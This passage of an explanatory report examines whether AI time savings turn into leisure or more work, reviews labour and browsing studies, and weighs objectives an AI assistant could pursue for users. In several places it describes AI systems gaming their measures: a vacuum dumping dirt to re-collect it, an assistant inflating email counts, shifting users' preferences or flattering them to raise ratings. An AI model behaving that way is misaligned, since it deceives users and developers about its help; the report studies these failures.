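People who saved more time were more likely to say that AI had made them more satisfied with their jobs. On a scale from −5 to 5, they rated the change in their satisfaction 0.039 points higher for each additional percent of working time saved, even among workers with the same change in output. That is only about 0.15 points at the average saving of 3.8 percent. The real effect could be smaller, because people who like AI may give favorable answers about both time saved and satisfaction. In Denmark, chatbot users reported higher job satisfaction less often than any other benefit.

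### Have workdays become longer?

Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025) reach a more pessimistic conclusion in *AI and the Extended Workday*, using American Time Use Survey diaries from 2004 to 2023. They excluded the technology sector to study people who use AI rather than those who develop it.

Their best-known result compares 2022 with 2023. The diaries do not record who used ChatGPT, so Jiang and colleagues ranked occupations from 1 to 100 by how much it could help with their tasks. For each step up the ranking, the change in weekly work between the two years was 0.075 hours greater. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile was therefore associated with 3.75 more hours of work a week (50 × 0.075), and with 3.85 fewer hours of leisure. Occupations where people already worked very long weeks showed no increase in work. The increase was larger in states where more people had searched for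 ChatGPT on Google in its first month.

The increase is hard to attribute to ChatGPT alone because it amounts to more than 10 percent of the average workweek in the sample, within about a year of the release. In late 2023, about 40 percent of the workers in Humlum and Vestergaard's exposed occupations had ever used ChatGPT for work. If American use was similar and only users' hours changed, each user would have had to work more than 9 extra hours a week to produce the difference. Other changes in offices in 2023, including how often people worked from home, may have contributed, since office jobs tend to rank high on measures of exposure to AI.

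Jiang and colleagues also looked at AI of all kinds over the whole two decades. They measured the exposure of about 950 occupations by having a language model score how closely each one's description matched each of more than 9,000 influential AI patents. People in occupations at the 75th percentile of exposure worked 2.25 hours a week more than people at the 25th. Within the same occupation over time, the difference was 1.15 hours. People in more exposed occupations had less leisure, mainly because they spent less time relaxing, socializing and traveling, while their screen time hardly differed.

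### Three explanations for longer hours

To explain these results, Jiang and colleagues use a standard model in which an employer pays a worker

pay = a + b × output

Here a is a fixed amount and b is the worker's share of what she produces. She decides how hard to work by comparing the extra pay with the extra effort. In the data, hours of work stand in for effort.

AI can make workers more productive, so that another hour of work earns them more. This encourages them to work longer, which economists call the substitution effect of higher pay. Hours were longest in occupations where AI mostly assists people instead of replacing them, which fits this explanation. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile on this measure of assistance was associated with 2.8 more hours of work a week and higher hourly pay.

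Closer monitoring can also lengthen the workday. If a worker's results depend largely on luck, tying her pay closely to those results makes her income risky, so the employer has to limit how much pay depends on them. Software that measures her effort more accurately lets the employer reward effort more strongly, and she responds by working more. Jiang and colleagues tested this using the sudden move to remote work in 2020. Among jobs that people could do from home, those most suited to AI surveillance saw larger increases in hours. The increase was 2.2 hours a week larger for jobs at the 75th percentile of suitability than for those at the 25th. There was no clear effect among self-employed people, who have no boss to monitor them. But this test concerns monitoring software rather than generative AI, and it began more than two years before ChatGPT was released.

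The last explanation is weak bargaining power. A productivity gain helps a worker afford more time off only if she receives it as income. If her employer keeps it, or competition passes it on to customers, she has a reason to work more and no extra income to spend on leisure. Where employers had the most trouble keeping staff, the increase in hours linked to AI was 2.9 hours a week smaller than elsewhere. It was also smaller in industries where a few companies dominated the market, perhaps because those companies had more profit to share.

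Employees did not seem happier in jobs more exposed to AI. In 2.6 million reviews on the website Glassdoor, overall satisfaction was lower in these jobs, even within the same company. But the difference between the 25th and 75th percentiles of exposure was only 0.026 points on a scale from 1 to 5, which few people would notice.

### Doing more because it feels possible

Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye studied how people's work changed at an American technology company with about 200 employees. The company paid for AI tools but did not require anyone to use them. From April to December 2025, the researchers observed the office two days a week, followed internal messages and conducted more than 40 interviews. They describe the results in *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, reprinted by the American Association for Physician Leadership.

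Employees took on tasks that had belonged to other people. For example, product managers and designers began writing code, which engineers then had to spend time reviewing and correcting. Work also spread into breaks. Since starting a task took only a line of text, people sent prompts during lunch or just before leaving their desks, and some later realized that their breaks no longer felt restful. Employees also kept more tasks going at once, sometimes by running several AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. One engineer who had expected to save time and work less told the researchers, "You just work the same amount or even more."

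These employees might still have gained, by the same argument as the family that chose to wash more laundry, because nobody had told them to do more and many found the extra work rewarding. But Ye told Laura Counts of Berkeley's Haas School of Business that while people were using the tools, they talked about momentum and new abilities. When they reflected on their work as a whole, some said they felt busier and less able to switch off.

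Ye also warned in the same interview that expectations can rise until the extra effort becomes the norm. An employee who wants to return to her old workload may then look slow next to her colleagues, although she could have kept it without trouble when the tools first arrived.

Ranganathan and Ye suggest that companies agree on rules for AI-assisted work, such as holding back non-urgent updates and setting aside uninterrupted time. They have not tested whether such rules help. Their study had no comparison company and did not measure total hours, and employees of a technology company may be unusually keen on AI. The study is good evidence of how saved time can turn into more work, but not of how often this happens.

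### More leisure on home computers

When a chatbot saves people time at home, no manager can fill it. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, studied how households use that time, with records of the websites Americans visited on their home computers between 2021 and 2024. They used a language model to sort 160,000 sites by purpose. It labeled Google and Amazon as productive, Facebook as leisure and YouTube as mixed. "Productive" includes schoolwork, shopping and looking for a job.

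People who start using ChatGPT may be changing their habits for other reasons. Someone who has just lost a job might use it to write cover letters and also spend more time online. Blank and colleagues therefore predicted who would adopt ChatGPT from households' browsing in 2021, before it existed. They calculated how much time each household spent on sites such as Wikipedia and the study site Quizlet, where ChatGPT could help with at least four of the five main activities. Households that spent more time on such sites were more likely to try ChatGPT later, even among households of similar age and income in the same metropolitan area.

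This 2021 measure is the study's instrument, meaning something that affects browsing only by changing whether people use ChatGPT. The calculation resembles the one for water taps in Tangier. A one-unit increase in the instrument, which is on a logarithmic scale, raised the chance of using ChatGPT by 1.9 percentage points and leisure browsing by 2.9 log points. Dividing one by the other gives the effect of ChatGPT itself:

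2.9 ÷ 0.019 ≈ 150 log points

A log point is about 1 percent for small changes, but an increase of 150 log points means that leisure browsing multiplied by about 4.5. Time on productive sites, including ChatGPT, did not change.

The direction of this result is more believable than its size. The estimate divides the change in leisure browsing by the change in adoption, and the instrument changed adoption so little that a small error in the browsing figure becomes a large error in the estimate. If these households would have increased their leisure browsing by 1 log point anyway, that alone would look like a 70 percent increase caused by ChatGPT. For example, many students were using study sites at home in 2021 because of the pandemic, and their habits may have changed by 2024 for other reasons. Still, households that scored high and low on the measure had similar trends in the year before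 ChatGPT came out, and the difference in leisure browsing appeared mainly in 2024, when more people were using ChatGPT.

Blank and colleagues think that ChatGPT made productive tasks faster and that people spent the time they saved on leisure. Browsing data support the first claim. Shortly before and after using ChatGPT, people spent about 80 percent of their browsing time on productive sites and 8 percent on leisure sites. Search engines and news also lost part of their share of browsing, while games gained share.

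The second part is less certain, because total time on the computer rose by a factor of about 3.5 while productive time on it stayed the same. The added leisure must have replaced time that the data do not cover, which may have been spent on chores, sleep, television or phones. A household that watched the same shows on a laptop instead of a television would seem to have gained leisure.

### How much faster did people get?

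The browsing records show how long people spent online but not what they got done. To estimate the gain in efficiency, Blank and colleagues first studied how households use extra computer time by looking at rainy periods, when people stay in and browse more. When total browsing rose by 1 percent, productive browsing rose by 0.93 percent and leisure browsing by 1.37 percent, so productive time normally grows about 0.68 times as fast as leisure time.

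After households adopted ChatGPT, leisure browsing rose by 151 log points. By the normal pattern, productive browsing should have risen by about 102 (0.68 × 151), but it rose by only 1. The model attributes the missing 101 log points to faster work:

(1 − η) × ln(g) = 1.02 − 0.01 = 1.01

Here g is how many times as fast people complete productive tasks, and η plays the same role as the elasticity e in the laundry example. If η is below 1, people spend less time on a task when it gets faster.

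The right-hand side, 1.01, corresponds to an increase of about 176 percent. If ChatGPT also improves leisure online, less of the change has to come from faster productive tasks, and the estimate can fall to 76 percent. Blank and colleagues present this range as the gain in efficiency and compare it with gains of 25 to 56 percent in workplace experiments.

But these percentages are scaled by (1 − η), so they are not gains in speed. To get the speed, one has to divide by (1 − η) first. The estimate of 76 percent assumes that η is about 0.84, which gives

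ln(g) = ln(1.76) ÷ 0.16 ≈ 3.5

That would make people more than 30 times as fast at productive tasks online. ChatGPT may speed up finding out how to fix a tap that much, but it is unlikely to do so for everything people do on productive sites, from shopping to schoolwork. The model probably produces such a high figure because the estimated jump in leisure is too large, or because much of that jump has nothing to do with faster tasks. The study is therefore some evidence that ChatGPT led to more leisure at home, but its estimate of efficiency is not reliable.

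### Why the studies disagree

The studies cover different people and count different things, so several of them could be right at once.

| Study | Data end in | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 2023 | One day's activities, by occupation | Whether a person used AI |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | December 2024 | Survey answers and official hours | Unrecorded work and breaks |
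| Blank and colleagues | December 2024 | Browsing on home computers | Phones and time offline |
| Suh and Oh | June 2025 | Workers' own estimates | Errors in those estimates |
| Ranganathan and Ye | December 2025 | Daily work at one company | What would have happened without AI |

Who controls the saved time probably explains much of the difference. A parent who plans a trip in ten minutes instead of an hour can spend the other fifty however she likes. An employee with a fixed list of tasks can take a longer break, unless her manager adds to the list. Someone whose work never runs out, like the engineers at the technology company, will move on to more work. American working hours rose less where employers struggle to keep staff, which also fits this pattern.

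Recorded hours don't show how people use the time they save at work. A Danish employee who saved an hour on emails would have the same recorded hours whether she spent it checking a colleague's AI-written report or drinking coffee. So the Danish records are compatible with both the breaks that Korean workers reported and the busier days at the technology company, but they are harder to reconcile with an increase of 3.75 hours a week. Denmark and the United States have different labor markets, but Humlum and Vestergaard observed who used chatbots and followed the same people over time, so their result deserves more weight.

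AI has also changed since researchers collected most of these data. The American diaries end in ChatGPT's first full year, and the Danish and browsing data end in 2024, when most people used AI by typing a question and reading the answer. Suh and Oh's survey is only slightly later. Ranganathan and Ye saw employees using agents, but earlier ones. All of these results predate today's agents, so the estimated time savings of 3 or 4 percent are probably too low for people who now hand over whole tasks.

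Agents also make it harder to say how much time a task takes. Suppose a programmer used to spend two hours fixing a fault. Now she spends 5 minutes describing it to an agent, which works alone for an hour, and 15 minutes checking the result. She has saved 100 minutes. But if she starts six repairs at once, she spends two hours on instructions and checks. She gets six times as much done, but has to switch between six problems. A time diary would still show two hours of work.

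## What could an AI assistant aim at on a user's behalf, and how does each aim fail?

Suppose a woman spends 10 hours a week answering 100 work emails, at 6 minutes each. An AI assistant starts drafting her replies, which cuts the time to 3 minutes per email, including checking the draft. This would save her 5 hours a week if she still answered 100 emails. But because she answers faster, people write back sooner and copy her in more often, and before long she is answering 160. Those take 8 hours, so she saves 2 hours a week and loses the other 3 to this rebound.

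Whether she has gained from those 3 hours depends on the 60 extra emails. She may be delighted if they come from new clients, but she has probably wasted the time if they are follow-up questions that nobody would have bothered to send before. The assistant's developers can easily count her emails and time her replies, but they can't tell from either figure which kind of email she is answering.

### From washing machines to assistants

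The history of labor-saving tools supports an argument about how developers should judge an assistant:

1. A tool can cut the time per task without reducing people's total work or giving them more leisure.
2. People may still gain in that case, but only if what they do with the saved time is worth it to them.
3. Minutes saved per task therefore do not show how much a tool has helped someone.
4. When developers train or select an assistant by some measure, its behavior tends to raise that measure, whether or not users benefit.
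5. Developers should therefore not make minutes saved an assistant's main objective.

The housework diaries are good evidence that faster tools can leave total work unchanged. The claim about training comes from AI research, where badly chosen measures are a familiar problem. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded each time it cleans up dirt. The robot gets the most reward by dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again.

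An assistant's design affects how much of a task people do as well as how long each unit takes. An assistant can draft a reply to a message its user would have ignored, or suggest a follow-up she had not thought of, whereas a washing machine cannot create more laundry. Even if the makers of washing machines helped families without asking what they did with their free time, the makers of assistants may still need to ask. This difference is an inference from how assistants work, and it is weaker for a tool that does only what the user asks.

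*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion from research on well-being, warning developers not to assume that a more efficient technology makes people better off by default. This rules out efficiency as the objective but leaves open what should replace it. The table applies seven candidate objectives to the email example.

| Objective | Data needed | Result in the email example |
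|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | Number of emails answered | Success, up from 100 to 160 |
| Minutes saved per task | Time per email, before and after | Success, 3 minutes each |
| Continued use | Usage records | Success, she uses it more every week |
| Revealed preference | Her choices | Success, she chose to answer all 160 |
| Reflective preference | Her view once she knows the facts | Depends on what the extra emails are worth to her |
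| Measured well-being | Repeated surveys | Probably too small a change to detect |
| Ability to direct her own life | What she could have done instead | Depends on whether she could have stayed at 100 |

### Counting tasks, minutes and use

The easiest objectives to measure all count the extra emails as a success. If developers reward an assistant for the number of emails it answers, it can do well by ending every reply with a question, because each response gives it another email to answer. Similarly, a vacuum cleaner rewarded for the amount of dirt it collects can do well by dumping the dirt and collecting it again.

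Minutes saved per task can overstate how much time the user gained. A developer who multiplies 3 minutes by 160 emails will report a saving of 8 hours a week, even if the user's total time on email fell by only 2 hours. The reported saving also grows as she gets more email. Comparing her total time on email before and after would give the correct figure, as long as nothing else about her job had changed. But an assistant could also score well on total time by hiding messages she needed to see.

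An assistant could aim at continued use, which seems to be a better sign of value because people tend to abandon tools that do not help them. According to *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026), companies that recommend videos and posts realized that clicks were a poor guide to what users wanted in the longer run, and switched to measures of long-term value. But they mostly measured long-term value by whether users kept coming back, which can miss addiction or make it worse. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) also warns against letting continued use become an assistant's implicit objective. An assistant that helped the woman leave a dozen mailing lists would fail by this measure, because it would have less to do the following week.

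### When people do more than they want

The usual defense of the extra emails is revealed preference. As with the family that chose to do more laundry, the argument is that she chose to answer the emails, so they must be worth her time. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how this reasoning can fail even when a company wants only to make its users happy. They compare the company to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away.

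In their model, a user looks at a series of items, such as posts or videos. She has an impulsive side and a considered side, and the model treats the considered side's wishes as what she really wants. After each item, there is a chance p that it appeals to her impulses, in which case she moves on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise her considered side decides whether to stay. An item is worth v to her on average while her considered interest lasts, and nothing afterward. Each item also costs her W, the value of what she could have been doing instead. If q is the chance after each item that her considered interest continues, then on an average visit

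items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first part of each formula covers the items she wants to see, and the second covers those she sees because she cannot stop. She stays away if the net benefit would be negative. Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9, so her considered interest lasts for 10 items on average.

| Chance that an item appeals to her impulses (p) | Items viewed | Net benefit |
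|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

As the items become harder to resist, she stays longer and benefits less. If the company chooses the design with the longest visits, she will get no benefit, and if it makes the items slightly harder to resist, she will quit. But long visits can be a good sign. If better content held her considered interest for 15 items and nothing tempted her to stay longer, she would also view 15 items, with a net benefit of 7.5. The company cannot use the length of her visits to tell these cases apart.

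In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the most tempting items are sometimes also more valuable, and then longer visits mean happier users up to a point. The model is theoretical and concerns media, so applying it to email is an inference. But an assistant that has a draft ready for every message makes the next email very easy to answer. An employee also cannot delete her work account when email stops being worth her time, so her net benefit could fall below zero.

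Even when she isn't acting on impulse, she might answer 160 emails because she enjoys it, hopes for a promotion or is afraid of her manager. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) points out that many sets of wants can fit the same behavior. It adds that people adapt their wants to what they think they can get. Someone who has never had a quiet afternoon may not think to want one.

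### Machines that are unsure what people want

An assistant could treat the user's wishes as something it still has to find out, rather than guessing an objective from behavior and then pursuing it. Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues describe this as a game between a person and a robot, which researchers now call an assistance game. Both receive the same reward, which depends on what the person wants. The person knows what that is, but the robot starts with only a range of possibilities. Both do best when the robot learns what the person wants and the person helps by teaching it.

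In one of their examples, a person makes two items, and a robot then makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.51 to her and a staple 0.49. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, but the robot might then infer that she strongly prefers paperclips and make 90, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02, but if the robot infers that she likes both about equally, it will make 50 of each, worth 50. She therefore does better by choosing items that teach the robot her preferences than by choosing what she would make alone. Earlier methods assumed that people act as if they were alone, so they did not account for this kind of teaching.

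The same reasoning applies to when an assistant should ask a question. Suppose the assistant thinks the woman is equally likely to care or not care about the 60 extra emails. Answering them leaves her better off by the equivalent of 4 hours if she cares and worse off by 3 if she doesn't. Asking her takes six minutes of her time.

- If it drafts replies without asking, the expected gain is 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 3 = 0.5 hours.
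- If it asks first, the expected gain is 0.5 × 4 − 0.1 = 1.9 hours.

If the assistant were 99 percent sure she cared about the emails, it would do slightly better by not asking (3.93 hours against 3.86). An assistant certain of its objective would never have a reason to ask.

The theory has become more practical since 2016. Early studies used simple grid worlds with at most about ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (2025) worked with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, which is closer to the variety of things people ask for. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for a person and an assistant who work together repeatedly.

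A harder problem is that the basic game assumes people know what they want. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) studied people who find out what they like only by trying things, while the robot sees their choices but not how much they enjoyed the results. They found that people who do better alone do not always do better with the robot's help, because the outcome then depends on how much the robot can learn from their choices. The woman may likewise need a few weeks with fewer emails before she knows whether she misses them. Her correspondents also have preferences, and Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) note in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* that when a robot serves several people, they may have reason to mislead it about what they want.

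### What she would want after thinking it over

If the assistant asks on a busy Monday whether to answer every email, the woman may say yes. On Sunday, after learning that the extra emails take 3 hours a week and that most need no reply, she may say no. Her Sunday answer is closer to a reflective preference. To learn it, the assistant needs to give her the relevant facts and ask at a calm moment, which takes some of her time.

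The assistant will usually have to guess what the user would say, and it may guess wrong. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* explains that the developer must then correct the preferences people actually show, and nobody can observe whether the correction is right. A developer who thinks email is a waste of time could easily conclude that any sensible user would agree. Well-informed people can also want things that harm themselves or others.

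*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that the problem is more basic than missing information. People work out their preferences from their values and reasons, often at the moment of choosing, so there may be no settled answer for an assistant to discover. Some options are also hard to compare, which a score that ranks every option would hide. For example, the woman may be unable to say whether 3 more hours with her children are worth more than a better chance of promotion, however long she thinks about it.

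Preferences also change, sometimes because of the assistant. A user might be happy in January to answer messages within a day, but by June, after months of the assistant's quick drafts, feel bad if she takes more than an hour. More information would not settle whether the assistant should serve her January preference or her June one. If it aims to satisfy whatever she currently prefers, it may even do better at that aim by shifting her preferences toward ones that are easier to satisfy.

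Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that an assistant can maximize a score in narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people know how to trade price against quality. For a general assistant, they propose a standard based on its role. A good assistant admits that it does not know everything about the user's values. When a choice is hard, it helps her understand the options but does not try to optimize her life. It lets her values develop without manipulating them, and it respects other people.

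This standard leads to sensible advice in the email example. The assistant would tell the user where her time was going and let her choose between family and promotion. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to agree on what a good assistant does, which would be difficult because an employer may think a good assistant answers every email. Developers would also need people to judge the assistant's behavior, and those people might approve of polite advice without noticing that it had no effect on the user's week.

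### Measuring whether life gets better

An assistant could instead aim directly at the user's well-being. Gabriel and colleagues describe three philosophical accounts of well-being: pleasure and the absence of pain, getting what one wants, or a list of good things such as knowledge and close relationships. These accounts can lead to different choices. The extra emails might make the woman's day less pleasant while helping her do the work she values most.

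Developers also need a way to measure well-being. Surveys, wearable devices and conversations could provide data, but they would give a company intimate knowledge of people's lives. Convenient measures can also be misleading. Gabriel and colleagues cite a study of people near the end of life in which illness explained only 20 percent of the variation in reported well-being. Even when a measure is closely correlated with well-being, changing it may not change well-being, because something else may cause both.

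For the email assistant, the effect would also be tiny. Two hours a week is about 17 minutes a day. Based on the differences Sharif and colleagues found in American diaries, that much extra free time would be associated with a life rating at most about 0.02 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10. Ratings vary so much from person to person that a developer comparing two versions of an assistant would need around 160,000 users in each group to detect such a difference reliably. A large company could run that test, but it could not tell from one woman's ratings whether the assistant had helped her.

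Any aim that depends on ratings also gives the assistant a reason to influence the ratings. It might cheer the user up just before the survey, or praise her for getting through her inbox. Gabriel and colleagues warn that people may adapt to an assistant in ways that make the original measures less useful, and that developers may mistake manipulation for help.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a more limited use of well-being. They want AI companies to offer at least one optional mode that they train and test for users' long-term well-being. Users who agreed would answer follow-up questions days or weeks later, such as whether they regretted a decision or had made progress toward a goal. Their answers would reveal harms that a rating at the end of a conversation misses. But the data would be sparse and delayed, and it would be hard to tell which piece of advice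 had affected the outcome.

They propose this for emotional support and life advice, and think immediate preferences are still a reasonable objective for summarizing, coding and many other productivity tasks. The email example suggests the boundary is less clear, because the woman may like every draft and still regret, a month later, how much of her week goes to email.

### Leaving people in charge

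The last objective in the table is the user's ability to direct her own life. It appeals to researchers partly because an assistant might serve it without knowing exactly what she wants. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) notes that an assistant can do harm if its guess about a user's goals is even slightly wrong. It proposes that the assistant maximize the user's empowerment, meaning her ability to change the world around her.

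*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) turns this into a method for training language models. The assistant writes the parts that are easy to predict and stops where several continuations are plausible, because the user probably has a decision to make there. In an email, it might fill in the greeting and the details of a meeting, then let the user decide whether to accept. But a choice can be predictable and still deserve thought. If a user has accepted every meeting for two years, the assistant may fill in "yes" even if she needs to reconsider that habit.

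Developers can also score an assistant's answers for how well they support the user's control. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) takes off 8 points when an assistant makes an important decision for the user or pushes hard for one option, and 4 when it steers the user subtly. It also takes off 7 points for giving a complete solution, on a separate scale for encouraging learning. That penalty makes sense for a student doing homework, but someone who only wants to send a routine reply would find an assistant that withholds complete solutions exhausting. Developers therefore have to know which kind of control a person cares about.

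Having more options is not enough either. The woman can now answer 160 emails without working 16 hours, but this helps her little if she doesn't want to answer that many. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) calls a benefit weak if it only lets people do something new, and meaningful if it improves their basic freedoms or advances their own plan for a good life. By that test, the benefit is meaningful if the assistant gives her time for something she values, or if the extra emails help her build a business she cares about. If her employer expects an immediate answer to everything, the assistant may leave her with less control than before, even though she can do more.

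User approval does not reliably show whether people are staying in charge. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for ones that risked distorting users' beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but users gave higher ratings to conversations with more of this risk. These riskier conversations included some in which Claude wrote entire personal messages that users apparently sent unchanged.

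### Is it paternalistic to steer people toward leisure?

An assistant that kept pushing the woman to stop working would be imposing someone else's idea of a good life. *Beneficent Intelligence* considers someone who is free to take time off but works long hours because the job is fulfilling, and concludes that respect for this person's plans counts against forcing time off. It allows an assistant to override someone's choice only if four conditions hold:

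- The assistant knows what the person would choose after careful thought.
- She does not know some fact that would change her mind.
- There is no way to tell her in time.
- The interference does not cost her more than the mistake would.

The paper's example is a man so absorbed in conversation that he steps onto the wrong train, and his friend pulls him off. An email assistant will almost never meet the third condition, because it can tell the user that her email now takes 8 hours a week instead of the 5 she expected. It therefore has good reason to tell her this, but hardly ever a reason to hold back her messages without permission.

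Anderson and colleagues would also let users choose how much the assistant challenges them. Users could ask it to carry out requests, think a problem through with them or coach them, and they could overrule it in any role. Anderson and colleagues admit that this does not remove all paternalism, since default settings and labels still influence people. But an assistant that prepares a reply to every message is not neutral either. It steers people toward email, just as one that recommends a walk steers them toward leisure.

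### What if people want to produce more?

Many people would rather use the time they save for better work than for rest. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) asked American workers about the tasks in their own occupations. They viewed automating 46.1 percent of the tasks positively, even after considering job loss and reduced enjoyment. The most common reason, chosen in 69.38 percent of cases, was to free up time for high-value work. Workers may hesitate to say in a survey about their jobs that they want to go home early, but it would be odd to dismiss such a common answer.

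Producing more may be urgent for people with little money. In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an interview study of Claude users in 159 countries, one person with no savings hoped AI would help them find a way out of living hand to mouth. An assistant would not help this person by recommending more leisure.

This is a good objection to aiming for leisure, but it does not support counting tasks. Suppose a freelancer spends 3 hours answering 60 extra emails, and they bring in $400 of work after her other costs. She might be very pleased. An employee whose 60 extra emails are group discussions gets nothing for the same 3 hours. The task count is the same for both, since each answered 160 emails at 3 minutes each, so an assistant has to know what each of them is trying to produce.

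### What a better assistant might do

The assistant could begin by asking what the saved time is for. Assistance games support asking when the answer would change what the assistant does, though this particular question is an inference from the history of labor-saving tools. To ask good questions, the assistant also needs to know what it is unsure about. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had a robot ask about the parts of a task it was least sure of and explain to the person what to pay attention to. In simulations with few questions, choosing questions this way improved on the standard method by up to 30.8 percent. In a study with people, the choice of questions and the explanations each helped the robot learn what participants wanted.

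An email assistant could apply this by telling the woman that she is answering 60 more emails than in the spring, mostly group discussions, and asking whether she wants drafts for those. Asking once a month would take a minute or two of her time. A 20-second question about every email would take 53 minutes a week, nearly half the time she has saved. Her answers may also be too hopeful. If she says the time is for exercise but never exercises, the assistant should ask again rather than start planning her workouts.

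The assistant could also suggest that she drop a task. *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (2026) found that workers are keen to have AI agents take over tasks they see as pointless. But if a task really is pointless, it is better to stop doing it. The paper's results do not test this inference. Suppose she spends 30 minutes a week on a report that five colleagues each skim for 6 minutes. Using an assistant to cut her time to 5 minutes saves 25 minutes a week, while dropping the report saves the six of them an hour in total.

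The assistant should not drop the report on its own, because an auditor may need it. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) explains that an assistant unsure of someone's goals has to be more cautious when acting for her than when advising her, since she can ignore bad advice. The user may not have the authority to drop the report either, so the assistant may help most by writing a short message asking her manager whether anyone still reads it.

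Any estimate of time saved should include checking and correcting, because they are labor too. If the woman spends 1 of her 3 minutes asking for the draft and 2 checking it, a developer who leaves out checking will report a saving of 5 minutes per email instead of 3. Mistakes she misses also take time. Suppose one reply in twenty causes a misunderstanding that takes her 20 minutes to sort out. That adds a minute to the average email, so 160 emails take 10 hours and 40 minutes, longer than she spent on email before she had the assistant.

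An assistant can also avoid raising the standard unless the user asks it to. It could keep her replies as short as they used to be, and send non-urgent ones at the time of day when she would normally have answered. This proposal is an inference from what happened with housework and from the experiments in which people overestimated how quickly senders wanted a reply. Some senders are in a hurry, so she should be able to turn this behavior off. The proposal would also do little about the standards of everyone else who has an assistant.

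Finally, the assistant could leave her the tasks she enjoys. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) found that joyful and creative tasks, and those that give workers a sense of freedom, are often highly exposed to AI. It suggests that one sign of success is workers spending more time with other people without an increase in their total workload. Developers could ask people which tasks to leave alone. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveys people about how much of each task they would hand over if AI could do all of it, and the reasons it offers for refusing include that a task feels too personal.

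The woman might spend an extra 30 minutes a week writing 10 of her emails herself because they go to a young colleague she likes to mentor. An assistant that developers judge by minutes saved would offer to draft those too. She may want that help in a very busy week, so the assistant should draft them when she asks but not offer every time she starts to write.

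## What do today's assistants aim at, and how do they affect their users?

Companies publish rules for how their AI assistants should behave, but the assistants' behavior depends on training, which makes some kinds of answers more likely than others. The need to earn money can also give companies a reason to prefer behavior that their rules discourage. For example, an answer that keeps someone chatting for no good reason might break the rules but still score well in training or bring in revenue.

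### What the published rules ask for

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganized the Spec on October 29, 2026, because more capable models need good judgment in situations their instructions do not cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values the Spec is now organized around: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves."

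The new Spec also distinguishes what people ask for from what they would want after thinking it over. According to a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" is least useful when people most need its help, and a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces that person's judgment with its own. OpenAI wants the model to mention what the user may have overlooked, for example that she might regret sending an angry email, and then leave the decision to her.

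Mowshowitz objects that the five values often conflict and that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The woman with 160 emails is a fairly hard case, because faithfulness to her request suggests drafting the next reply, while concern for her agency suggests telling her how much of her week the replies take.

Other rules concern OpenAI's own interests. In the version of the Spec from a year earlier, OpenAI (2025) barred its models from pursuing revenue or selling upgrades for the company's sake. In one example, a user who is short of money asks about moving to a paid plan, and the model should tell him that the free plan may be enough. The same version barred models from forming relationships with users that weaken their desire for human company. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a commitment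 to optimize answers for users' benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site."

Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) wrote Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude’s Constitution*, with contributions from several Claude models. It relies more on character and judgment than on rules. Under it, Claude should consider a user's deeper goals and long-term well-being as well as the immediate request. Claude should be engaging only in the way a good friend is, someone people visit because it improves their lives and not because they feel compelled to. Relying on Claude is acceptable when users would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, but if she has said she wants to improve, Claude should help her learn.

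Google has published less on these questions. Its guidelines for the Gemini app say the app should be as helpful as possible while avoiding harm. They mostly list kinds of harmful content and give little guidance on reliance or on how much time people should spend with the app.

OpenAI and Anthropic admit that their models do not always follow the rules set for them. OpenAI says that its Model Spec often describes behavior it expects its models to reach up to three months later, and that training can teach a model things nobody intended. Anthropic uses its constitution directly in training but warns that Claude's answers may fall short of it.

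### How training on approval rewards flattery

After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process, which works like this:

1. The model writes answers to a prompt.
2. Several reward signals rate each answer, for example on whether it is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.
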